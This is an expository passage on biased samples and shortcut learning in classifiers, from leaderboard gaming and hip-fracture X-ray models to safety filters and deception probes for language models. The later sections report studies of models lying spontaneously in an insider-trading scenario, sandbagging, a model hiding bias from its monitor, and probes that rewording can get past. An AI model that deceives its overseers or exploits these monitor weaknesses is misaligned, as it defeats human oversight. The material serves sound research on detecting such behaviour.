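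LMArena objects that the experiment is not evidence about its leaderboard, because no people voted. ArenaHard's ranking of existing models correlates at 98.6% with Arena's, but this doesn't guarantee that a model trained to do better on one will do equally well on the other. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that language model judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, so some of the gain may come from a style that GPT-4o rated highly. The experiment is good evidence that training on data resembling a test raises the score on that test, but weaker evidence about how many places a company could gain on Arena.

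### The mix of prompts and rivals

A model's rank depends on which prompts and opponents the sample contains. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, explain that Bradley–Terry scores in effect rank models by their average chance of beating the others in the pool. Adding an opponent that one model beats unusually easily therefore raises that model relative to all its competitors. In data from 100,000 Arena votes, adding ten copies of a well-chosen opponent lifted one model from 19th place to 4th, although most models gained between one and seven places. Adding votes on prompts in a language that a model handles well has a similar effect.

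The mix of prompts can shift without any manipulation. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Over the same period, the site almost stopped showing many older models, so their scores rested on the earlier prompts. A model that was good at Russian could have climbed the ranking with no change to its weights, but only if the site was still showing it to voters.

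## Testing which predictors a model uses, and repairing its reliance

A matched sample can help researchers find out what a model has learned, although it is a poor guide to which model to release. If they suspect that a model relies on age, they can build a test set in which cases and controls have the same ages. A model that uses only age will then score no better than chance, while one that also uses other predictors will keep some of its accuracy.

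### Hip fractures and hospital scanners

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The researchers had about 23,600 images from a New York hospital group, 3% of them with a fracture. A neural network trained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, which the researchers condensed to ten. They then trained a logistic regression to predict fractures from those ten numbers, using 17,587 images, 572 of them with fractures.

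A model could use the same ten numbers to predict hospital variables. It could distinguish the two most common scanners with an AUC of 1.00, and identify whether a doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. Most of these hospital variables were associated with fractures, so a model could predict fractures fairly well without using the bone's appearance.

To test whether it did, the researchers kept all 207 fractures in their test data and picked a similar number of controls in four ways.

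| Test set | What the controls share with the fracture patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,970 test images | Nothing by design | 0.78 |
| Random controls | Nothing by design | 0.77 |
| Matched on demographics | Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | Also scanner, department, order priority and others | 0.52 |

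With full matching, the model could no longer distinguish fractures from controls. As expected, discarding controls at random hardly changed the AUC. Matching on only age and sex made almost no difference either, so a researcher who stopped after that test would have concluded that the model was sound.

Matching on the patient variables also happened to equalise the odds of a fracture on the two most common scanners. Some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore come from the scanner and not from pain or falls.

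### How much the fracture test proves

Badgeley and colleagues conclude that their model predicted fractures indirectly, through the matched variables. That is a good explanation for most of the 0.78, but an AUC of 0.52 does not prove that the model had learned nothing about fractures. The 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58 is consistent with a weak signal.

Heavy reliance on a matched variable can also mask a real signal. On the age-matched sample of the invented population, the model trained on everyone had a lower AUC than the symptom-only model (0.59 compared with 0.64), although it uses the symptom too. Comparing each case only with controls of the same age removes the noise that age adds, and the model trained on everyone then also scores 0.64. Badgeley and colleagues could have done something similar by counting how often a fracture scored higher than its own matched control.

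Adding the image to the patient and hospital records raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, which suggests that the images contained information the records did not. That information could be signs of fracture, or it could be details missing from the records, since the researchers had to estimate some patients' body mass index.

Matching may also select controls whose images are harder for anyone to read. People who resemble fracture patients in every recorded way are often old people who recently fell and needed an urgent X-ray, and they may have worn joints or other injuries. Radiologists could read both the random and the matched test sets to measure how much harder the matched one is, much as Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on their own contrast sets.

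The researchers ran the same test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls. So matching does not necessarily make it impossible for a model to perform well. But the Adelaide data recorded fewer variables, so the matching was less thorough, and this model could still rely on something nobody recorded.

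The Adelaide model had twice as many training images as the New York model and four times the fracture rate, so it had roughly eight times as many fractures to learn from. It first found the hip joint, cropped the image around it and examined it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, while the New York model worked from whole X-rays shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels. Condensing the New York model's features to ten numbers probably hurt its performance further, because the method keeps whatever varies most between images, and a thin fracture line would hardly register. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. The New York experiment is from 2019 and used a deliberately simple model, so it is better evidence for the value of matched tests than for what image models in general rely on.

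At the same hospitals, with the same scanners and referral habits, the model should still reach an AUC of about 0.78, so the AUC of 0.52 is also not an estimate of its performance in use. At a hospital with a single scanner, it might do much worse. Even where its AUC was 0.78, it would add little for a doctor who already knew that the patient was 85 and had just fallen. The doctor might treat the model's score as independent evidence and count the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if they were independent. The resulting AUC was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model that accounted for their overlap.

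### Scrambling, editing and heat maps

A matched test requires a record of the suspected predictor for every example and enough controls to match. Alternatives are to shuffle the predictor's values across examples, edit the predictor in individual examples, or calculate an *attribution score*, an estimate of how much each part of the input contributed to one prediction. These alternatives can give very different results when two predictors are correlated.

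The state pension from the previous section is an extreme case, because all old people and no young people draw it. The three models below split the same total weight differently between age and the pension, so they make identical predictions and each has an AUC of 0.82.

| Coefficients | AUC on the age-matched test | AUC after scrambling age | Change in odds when only age is edited |
|---|---|---|---|
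| Age 2.30, pension 0 | 0.59 | 0.61 | × 10 |
| Age 1.15, pension 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.78 | × 3.2 |
| Age 0, pension 2.30 | 0.59 | 0.82 | × 1 |

The matched test gives the same result for all three, because matching on age also matches on the pension. The test can show that a model relies on a person's old age in some form, but it cannot identify which form. The same thing happened when matching on symptoms also balanced the scanners.

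Scrambling age in the second model lowers the AUC only to 0.78, as little as scrambling the symptom does in the original model. Scrambling the pension has the same effect, so a developer who scrambled them one at a time could conclude that neither matters much. Scrambling both together lowers the AUC to 0.61 in every model. Scrambling also creates people who cannot exist, such as 25-year-olds with a state pension, and a neural network may handle them less predictably than a logistic regression does.

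Editing comes closest to the definition of reliance because it changes one predictor and holds the rest fixed. But, as the table shows, it finds only the weight on the predictor the tester thought to edit. In a logistic regression, attribution scores usually multiply each coefficient by the predictor's value or its distance from the average, so they divide the credit between age and the pension in the same arbitrary way as the coefficients.

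In images, it can be hard to edit one thing at a time. DeGrave and colleagues could swap a letter on an X-ray, but a scanner affects every pixel. Blanking out part of an image can also influence the prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and another picture below. They point out that a network may take a blank top half as evidence for a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

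Software can also search for a small, realistic change that flips the model's decision. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give an example from a model that recognises smiling. One edit changed the person's mouth to a smile. Another left the mouth the same but made a watermark more visible, which suggests that the model was using the watermark. The search has to keep the image realistic because a faint pattern of noise can otherwise easily flip a network's decision without showing which predictors it normally uses.

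For images, researchers often display attribution scores as a heat map. This works well for a watermark in a corner, but less well for a scanner, which affects the whole image. High scores over the hip joint would not show whether the network had detected a fracture or the brightness typical of one machine. Heat maps are therefore most useful for suggesting which predictors to check with an edit or a matched test.

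### Restoring the population

The wrong repair makes a model worse, and the right one depends on whether the predictor will still predict the outcome when the model is used. A model trained on age-matched data relies too little on age, so the developer should make the data resemble the population again. A model that relies on the scanner needs the opposite repair, which breaks the association between scanner and outcome in the data.

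The least invasive way to restore the population is to leave the training data unchanged and choose between models using full-population data. This can find a good model only if the developer has trained one. It also takes a lot of data. If ten validation images show the rare combination that exposes a shortcut, and a model gets seven right, the standard error of its accuracy on them is about 14 percentage points. Delzer and Bender tested repair methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts, and found that the shortage of images with the rare combination made model selection and tuning unreliable.

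If the developer knows each person's chance of entering the sample, inverse-probability weighting can make the sample match the population without new data. Survey statisticians have used this method for decades, and *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a nine-step guideline for machine learning. Its example is a large American health survey that deliberately over-represents older people. People aged 60 to 79 make up 40% of adults in the sample but 27% of adults in the population.

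Weights can enter both the training and the evaluation. For the evaluation, each pair of one case and one control counts in proportion to the product of their weights:

weighted AUC = Σ wᵢ × wⱼ × (1 if case i scores above control j, ½ if they tie) / Σ wᵢ × wⱼ

One logistic regression that predicted diabetes from age and body mass index had an AUC of 0.743 when evaluated without weights and 0.775 when evaluated with them. The weighted figure is higher, probably because young adults make up a larger share of the population than of the sample, and age easily separates them from most people with diabetes.

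Weighted training had a less consistent effect. When Oh and colleagues trained XGBoost with and without weights, the weighted AUC was 0.830 and 0.809 respectively, although the confidence intervals overlapped. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, weighted training did slightly worse, at 0.763 compared with 0.768. The first comparison probably scored the models on their own training data, since the unweighted AUC was 0.78 there and only 0.74 in cross-validation, which would make the cross-validated result more reliable. A flexible model with two predictors may have had little to gain from weights. The researchers advise anyone who can make only one change to weight the evaluation.

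They also recommend keeping people from the same sampled area together when splitting the data, so that a model cannot score well by memorising local peculiarities. In their example, this left only 6 of 15 planned test rounds usable, because the others had too few people or too few cases of diabetes.

*On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, by Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), uses known sampling probabilities to obtain a stronger guarantee for a narrower purpose. A statistics office might want to estimate how many people in a country are unemployed after surveying only some of them. The method trains an algorithm on a random part of the sample, measures its errors on the rest, and averages over many such splits. It then corrects every prediction for people outside the sample:

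corrected prediction = average prediction − average held-out error

If held-out predictions average 14% and the true rate among those people is 12%, the method subtracts two percentage points from everyone's prediction. When people had unequal chances of selection, it weights each person's error by 1/π − 1, where π is that person's chance of selection, so someone with a one-in-ten chance represents nine people the survey missed. The estimated total is then exactly right on average across all the samples the survey could have drawn, even if the algorithm describes the world poorly.

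The guarantee covers only totals, and Zhang and colleagues leave individual predictions to future work. Like correcting the intercept, the method does not change the ranking of the predictions or how much the model relies on any predictor.

None of these methods can help with people who had no chance of entering the sample. Chauhan and colleagues suggest not making predictions for them. One part of their system identifies the people in the target population who resemble those in the study, and another makes predictions only for that group. The system outperformed existing corrections on synthetic and partly synthetic data, but doctors may most need predictions for the people it leaves out.

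### Retraining only the last layer

To stop a model from relying on a shortcut, developers can balance the groups formed by the label and the shortcut. This is matching on the shortcut, and it is appropriate here because the model should give the shortcut no weight. But balancing a whole training set can mean discarding most of it. In the Waterbirds dataset, the smallest of the four groups has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so cutting every group to that size would leave 224.

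Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a small balanced set is enough if the developer retrains only the last layer of the network. This layer takes the features that the earlier layers have computed and weights them to reach a decision. Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
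3. Take held-out examples with group labels. Keep all of the smallest group and a random selection of equal size from each of the others.
4. Run these examples through the frozen layers and record the features, z.
5. Fit a new logistic regression from z to the label, choosing the weights w that minimise the prediction error plus λ × Σ|w|. The penalty sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
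6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with ten random selections and average the weights.

The only setting to tune is λ, and the retraining takes minutes. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining on four datasets. CivilComments consists of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
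|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Giving most weight to the worst group throughout training produced worst-group results within three percentage points of these on every dataset, but it requires group labels for all the training data. The average fell because the shortcut helps on data with the original mix of groups.

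The method depends on the frozen layers having already learned the right features. There is good evidence that they often have. An ordinary network trained on Waterbirds classified 73.8% of the worst group correctly, and 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network could evidently recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. Its pretraining on a large general collection of photographs surely helped, but networks without pretraining behaved similarly on the two-part images. The main exception was when the shortcut predicted the label perfectly and the other half of the image was a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit.

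Accuracy in the worst group is indirect evidence of which predictors a model relies on. A more direct test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard network classified these images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their normal textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. So the last layer controls some of the network's reliance on texture, but the earlier layers seem to account for more of it.

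### A repair that may have added a shortcut

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but none of the malignant ones did. To balance the groups, the researchers pasted images of patches onto photographs of malignant lesions in the validation and test data.

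| Test group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The retrained model found many more of the malignant lesions but raised more false alarms on benign lesions without a patch. Le and colleagues also found from heat maps that the model still responded to the patches in some images. Some features seemed to respond to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and reweighting cannot separate the two when they share a feature. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the heat maps may be inaccurate.

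Judging by the group accuracies, the retrained model may instead have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, because every pasted patch in the balanced data was on a malignant lesion. In both classes, it was right more often with a patch than without one. If it had ignored patches, adding one to a malignant photograph would have changed little, and if it still took patches as a sign of a benign lesion, adding one would have made it miss more cancers. If it did learn to distinguish them, the repair replaced one shortcut with another, and the test set could not reveal this because it contained the same pasted patches. Pasting patches onto benign photographs as well would have been a simple check.

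### When nobody can name the shortcut

Balancing groups requires labels for the shortcut, but developers often do not know what the shortcut is. Some earlier experiments appeared to show that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data have the same imbalance as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that it mostly does not help in that case. They varied the size of the rare groups from 5% of the common ones to equality, separately for the training data and the held-out data. Retraining tended to improve performance on the worst group only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it reduced performance when they were less balanced. Equal groups were not always best, and on MultiNLI performance on the worst group fell slightly as the groups approached equality.

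The earlier successes had other causes. In Waterbirds, the standard validation set is better balanced than the training set, so anyone who retrained on it balanced the groups unintentionally. In other experiments, a poor class-balancing method had weakened the original network, which left more room for improvement.

Automatic feature reweighting needs no group labels. It gives more weight to held-out examples that the first network gets wrong, in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the network's probability for the correct label. With γ set to 4, an example with p = 0.10 counts 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. If the network relies on the background, the examples with low p will mostly be birds on unusual backgrounds, so the weights roughly balance the groups. Hill and colleagues argue that this balancing explains the method's success. The method should work less well when the network's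 mistakes have other causes, such as wrong labels, because those examples would also gain weight.

Another option is to look for the groups automatically by clustering heat maps. If the maps in one cluster all highlight a watermark, a person can label the whole cluster at once. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, this method worked poorly for complex features and for very small groups, which matter most for the repair.

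*Counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which did best in the comparison, needs no group labels. It edits each training image until the model changes its decision, and an expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If the model now predicts "smiling" but the expert sees only a stronger watermark, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label, "not smiling". Retraining on many such images weakens the link between the watermark and smiling, and the developer can repeat the process if the model starts relying on another shortcut. Unlike the other methods compared, it can also add images to a group that had none.

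An expert still has to judge many edited images. Researchers can use an unbiased model instead for experiments, but a developer who had such a model would have little need for the repair. Bender helped invent the method, so other researchers need to confirm its first-place ranking.

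## Classifiers that oversee AI systems

AI companies use classifiers to catch dangerous requests and dishonest answers, but they can rarely train them on full-population data. If one message in 10,000 asks for help with a cyberattack, a random sample of 100,000 messages contains about ten such requests, and someone would have to check all 100,000 to find them. Examples of deception are even harder to collect, because a reader often cannot tell whether a model knew its answer was false. Developers therefore write positive examples themselves or prompt a model to produce them, then choose negatives to go with them.

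An *input filter* classifies a user's request before the model answers it. A *reward model* scores answers, and developers train a language model to produce answers that score highly. An *activation probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, whose predictors are a language model's activations instead of the text itself. Activations are the thousands of numbers the model uses internally to represent each token (a word or part of a word). A probe can serve as an input filter and needs very little extra computation, because the language model has already computed the activations.

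### How many alarms are real

Suppose a filter catches 95% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one message in 10,000 is dangerous. A million messages would then look like this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged messages | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106. On a curated test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless messages, 95 of every 96 alarms would be real.

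For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. A small test set cannot show whether a filter achieves this. Even a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 300 of them. Ordinary traffic is plentiful and nearly all of it is harmless, so developers can estimate the false-positive rate from the share of it that the filter flags.

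*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that looks for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers were trained on synthetic examples. The final version flagged 0.05% of the company's real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. If one message in 10,000 were dangerous and each system caught 95% of those, about one in five flagged messages would be dangerous at the lower rate and one in 40 at the higher rate. The actual proportions depend on how common dangerous requests are, which can't be determined from the flag rate.

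The final system has two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic, and a second one that uses more compute checks only what the first one flags. In an intermediate version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If the first stage misses few dangerous messages, their base rate is about ten times as high in the flagged traffic as in all traffic. However, the flagged harmless messages are the ones that already looked suspicious, so the second classifier will probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary messages.

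### Training a deception probe

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of examples that gave a model opposite instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives an example in which one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The response to both prompts is the same sentence about the blue whale. The probes are logistic regressions trained on the activations at every response token except the last five (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026).

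In this contrast pair, the instruction changes but the answer stays the same. Because the answer is equally true in both versions, the probe can learn from the pair only how to distinguish a model with deceptive instructions from one with honest instructions, not how to distinguish a lie from a true statement.

The test settings were more realistic. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses four of them: one with role-playing, two with insider trading, and one with *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In the insider-trading scenario, a model acts as a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it an opportunity to lie without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026)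 therefore describes the experiment as training on instructed deception and testing on spontaneous deception. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, cite the experiment as evidence that probes can generalise from simple factual statements to strategic deception.

Later experiments suggest that the instruction remains an important part of what such probes detect. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes detected a deceptive prompt whether or not the model then succeeded in deceiving. They might still be useful for noticing that a model has deceptive instructions, but not for checking its answers. Probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs also failed after trivial changes in style. Adding examples in four other styles to the training data made them work on new styles, so at least this shortcut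 seems fairly easy to remove.

### What counts as deception

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question whether anyone can yet test a deception probe properly. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

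A model may give a false or misleading answer out of habit, without planning to deceive. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, and the monitor did not detect the bias. The model could have planned this or acquired a habit of writing that way.

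The model may also be writing fiction. In an example from MASK, a set of prompts for measuring honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether any documents are missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The model may be doing the same in the insider-trading scenario, since the prompt gives it an elaborate character to play.

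A prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini admit that it wasn't. But when the MASK prompts led Gemini to give a false identity, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. A researcher who labelled both false identities as lies would probably be wrong about the first.

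One solution is to label an example as deceptive only if the model writes out a plan to deceive before answering. This makes the labels more reliable, but every positive example then contains a written plan, so the probe could learn to recognise the plan instead of the deception. Another solution is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce, but the researcher still has to establish what the model believes.

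Smith and colleagues accept that probes trained on simple examples may work on strategic deception, but argue that without trustworthy examples nobody can check. This weakens the evidence from the insider-trading tests, although a probe that detects false statements in role-play could still be useful for other purposes.

### Giving true and false answers the same prompt

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid some of the labelling problem by using a simpler definition of a lie, an answer that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers.

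At first, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could separate them by the prompt alone. The researchers then matched the answers on the prompt by putting both after the same character prompt. In a third test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, when the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

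The table gives the AUC for separating true from false answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The first two probes are by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Stories in which a character deceives or is honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
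| Replies to "Did you lie?" after instructed lies and truths | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probes in the first and third rows were trained on data in which the prompt revealed the label, and they did worse than chance once the prompts were the same. The probe in the fourth row was trained on answers that shared a prompt, and matching the prompts hardly affected its performance. This is good evidence that a probe will use the prompt if the prompt reveals the label in its training sample.

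The formatting results are harder to interpret. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that probes confuse honesty with obedience, and that this partly explains why they fail with the character prompts. But the probe that scored worst on the formatting test was the best of the earlier probes when the prompts were the same. Obedience to a formatting rule may therefore have little to do with obedience to a character prompt.

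Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe themselves. Its extra training questions reward a probe for ignoring obedience, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 on the character prompts is more impressive, because its training data contained no such characters. The researchers expect it to rely on other shortcuts they did not test.

Their definition also counts flat-earth claims as lies when the user has asked the model to play a flat-earther. A probe for intent to deceive should not flag these claims, so a low score here does not necessarily mean that the probe fails at its original purpose.

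### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of honest and dishonest answers. It could almost perfectly distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones that a language model had been prompted to give, but it did little or no better than chance when the dishonest answers were spontaneous. The pattern was the same for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

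Prompted lies may be more blatant than spontaneous ones, just as the cancers on a hospital ward are more advanced than those at a clinic. Labelling errors may also partly explain why the probe missed some spontaneous lies. In one missed example, an AI system has to tell a religious leader how safe his donation shipments are after an audit found that explosives had passed through undetected. The answer labelled "deceptive" reveals this finding in almost the same words as the answer labelled "truthful", and the probe gave both a 9% probability of being a lie. In at least two other missed examples, the "deceptive" answer also discloses much of what it was supposed to hide. The sample of spontaneous lies was small, so a few such errors could affect the result, which may reflect the difficulty of labelling as much as the limits of the probe.

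The experiment provides firmer evidence about false alarms. When the probe was trained and tested on answers from the same dataset, with a threshold low enough to catch 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged less than 3% of honest answers for models with more than 1 billion parameters. When the probe was trained on MASK instead, the rate exceeded 30% for the Qwen models. A change in who wrote the answers could also raise the rate. At the most sensitive thresholds, a probe trained on text from other language models wrongly flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's own honest answers.

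### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Filters can also learn the wording of dangerous requests instead of their meaning. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of safe prompts to detect this. A typical one asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Llama 2, a language model Meta released that year, refused many of the safe prompts. *XSTest* attributes this to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. Removing the model's default instructions reduced the refusals but did not eliminate them.

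Llama 2 is an old model, but researchers have used the same prompts to test more recent classifiers. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same sources as the training data, but they wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on similar data, so the probes needed little information beyond a request's wording.

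The researchers tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request and keeping the rest, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then reworded these harmless requests. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained with AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Language model | Original data | Harmful part replaced | Replaced and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
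| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified about three quarters of the harmless replacements as harmful, but classified most of them as harmless after rewording. The probes therefore relied heavily on how the requests were phrased.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mostly capture shallow patterns. Their training samples made this result likely, because the harmful and harmless requests came from separate collections with different styles. In another test, the harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions and the harmless ones from Alpaca, which consists largely of commands. On AdvBench, whose harmful requests are also mostly commands, these probes recognised at most 15% of the requests as harmful. They may have learned to tell questions from commands. The experiment is strong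 evidence against training on such a sample, but it shows less about what a probe could learn from a better one.

Developers can improve the sample by adding *hard negatives*, harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. These serve as the controls in a matched sample, and adding them can reduce the weight a classifier gives a predictor by too much or too little. Suppose the word "exploit" appears in 60% of dangerous requests, 60% of harmless questions about computer security, and 0.5% of other harmless messages. In real traffic, 1% of harmless messages are about computer security.

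| Harmless messages in the training sample | Share with the word | Odds ratio for the word |
|---|---|---|
| No security questions | 0.5% | About 300 |
| 1% security questions, as in real traffic | 1.1% | 135 |
| 50% security questions | 30% | 3.5 |
| Only security questions | 60% | 1 |

A filter trained without hard negatives would rely on the word "exploit" more than twice as heavily as it should, while one trained with only hard negatives as its harmless examples would ignore the word. Even the correct odds ratio does not justify refusing every message that contains "exploit", because if one message in 10,000 is dangerous, only about one in 180 messages with the word is dangerous. Some refusals of harmless requests therefore come from ignoring the base rate, even when the filter weights the word correctly.

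### Probes on Gemini's traffic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts selected short attacks and hard negatives, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax data breach happened. Other negatives came from ordinary traffic. The researchers took the training traffic from one Google product and the test traffic from another, so that the test would include some of the changes that occur when a probe is in use.

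The change in length was the most damaging. The training prompts were short, while the long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the requests.

| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on short hard negatives | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
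|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 14.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only 1/9,000 of the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the weights must add up to one, so a very long prompt can still dilute them. Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The sliding-window probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which let it do nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

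Taking the highest score can cause false alarms on long texts, as with the sepsis model's peak scores. A linear probe scored by the peak of a moving average flagged 13.6% of the long ordinary prompts.

They chose each probe's threshold, and the best of 100 training runs, by a weighted error on validation data. A one-point increase in the percentage of ordinary prompts falsely flagged counted ten times as much as a one-point increase in the percentage of attacks missed, and 25 times as much as a one-point increase in the percentage of hard negatives falsely flagged. Even so, if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts.

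A weighted average can hide a serious failure. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks had a combined test error of 3.53%. Another probe missed only 0.4% of them but raised false alarms on 7.8% of long ordinary prompts, and its combined error was 5.35%. A developer who compared only the combined errors would pick the first probe, which might be a poor choice if many users send long prompts.

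The sliding-window probe also flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. If one in 10,000 messages were an attack, about 1 in 78 of the probe's alarms on short prompts would be real. Kramár and colleagues recommend using a language model to check cases where the probe is uncertain. This combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Their findings contributed to the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

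### Reward models and style

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. It gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses for its rankings. If the better answers in the sample also tend to be longer or more neatly formatted, the reward model can learn to score answers on their style as well as their content.

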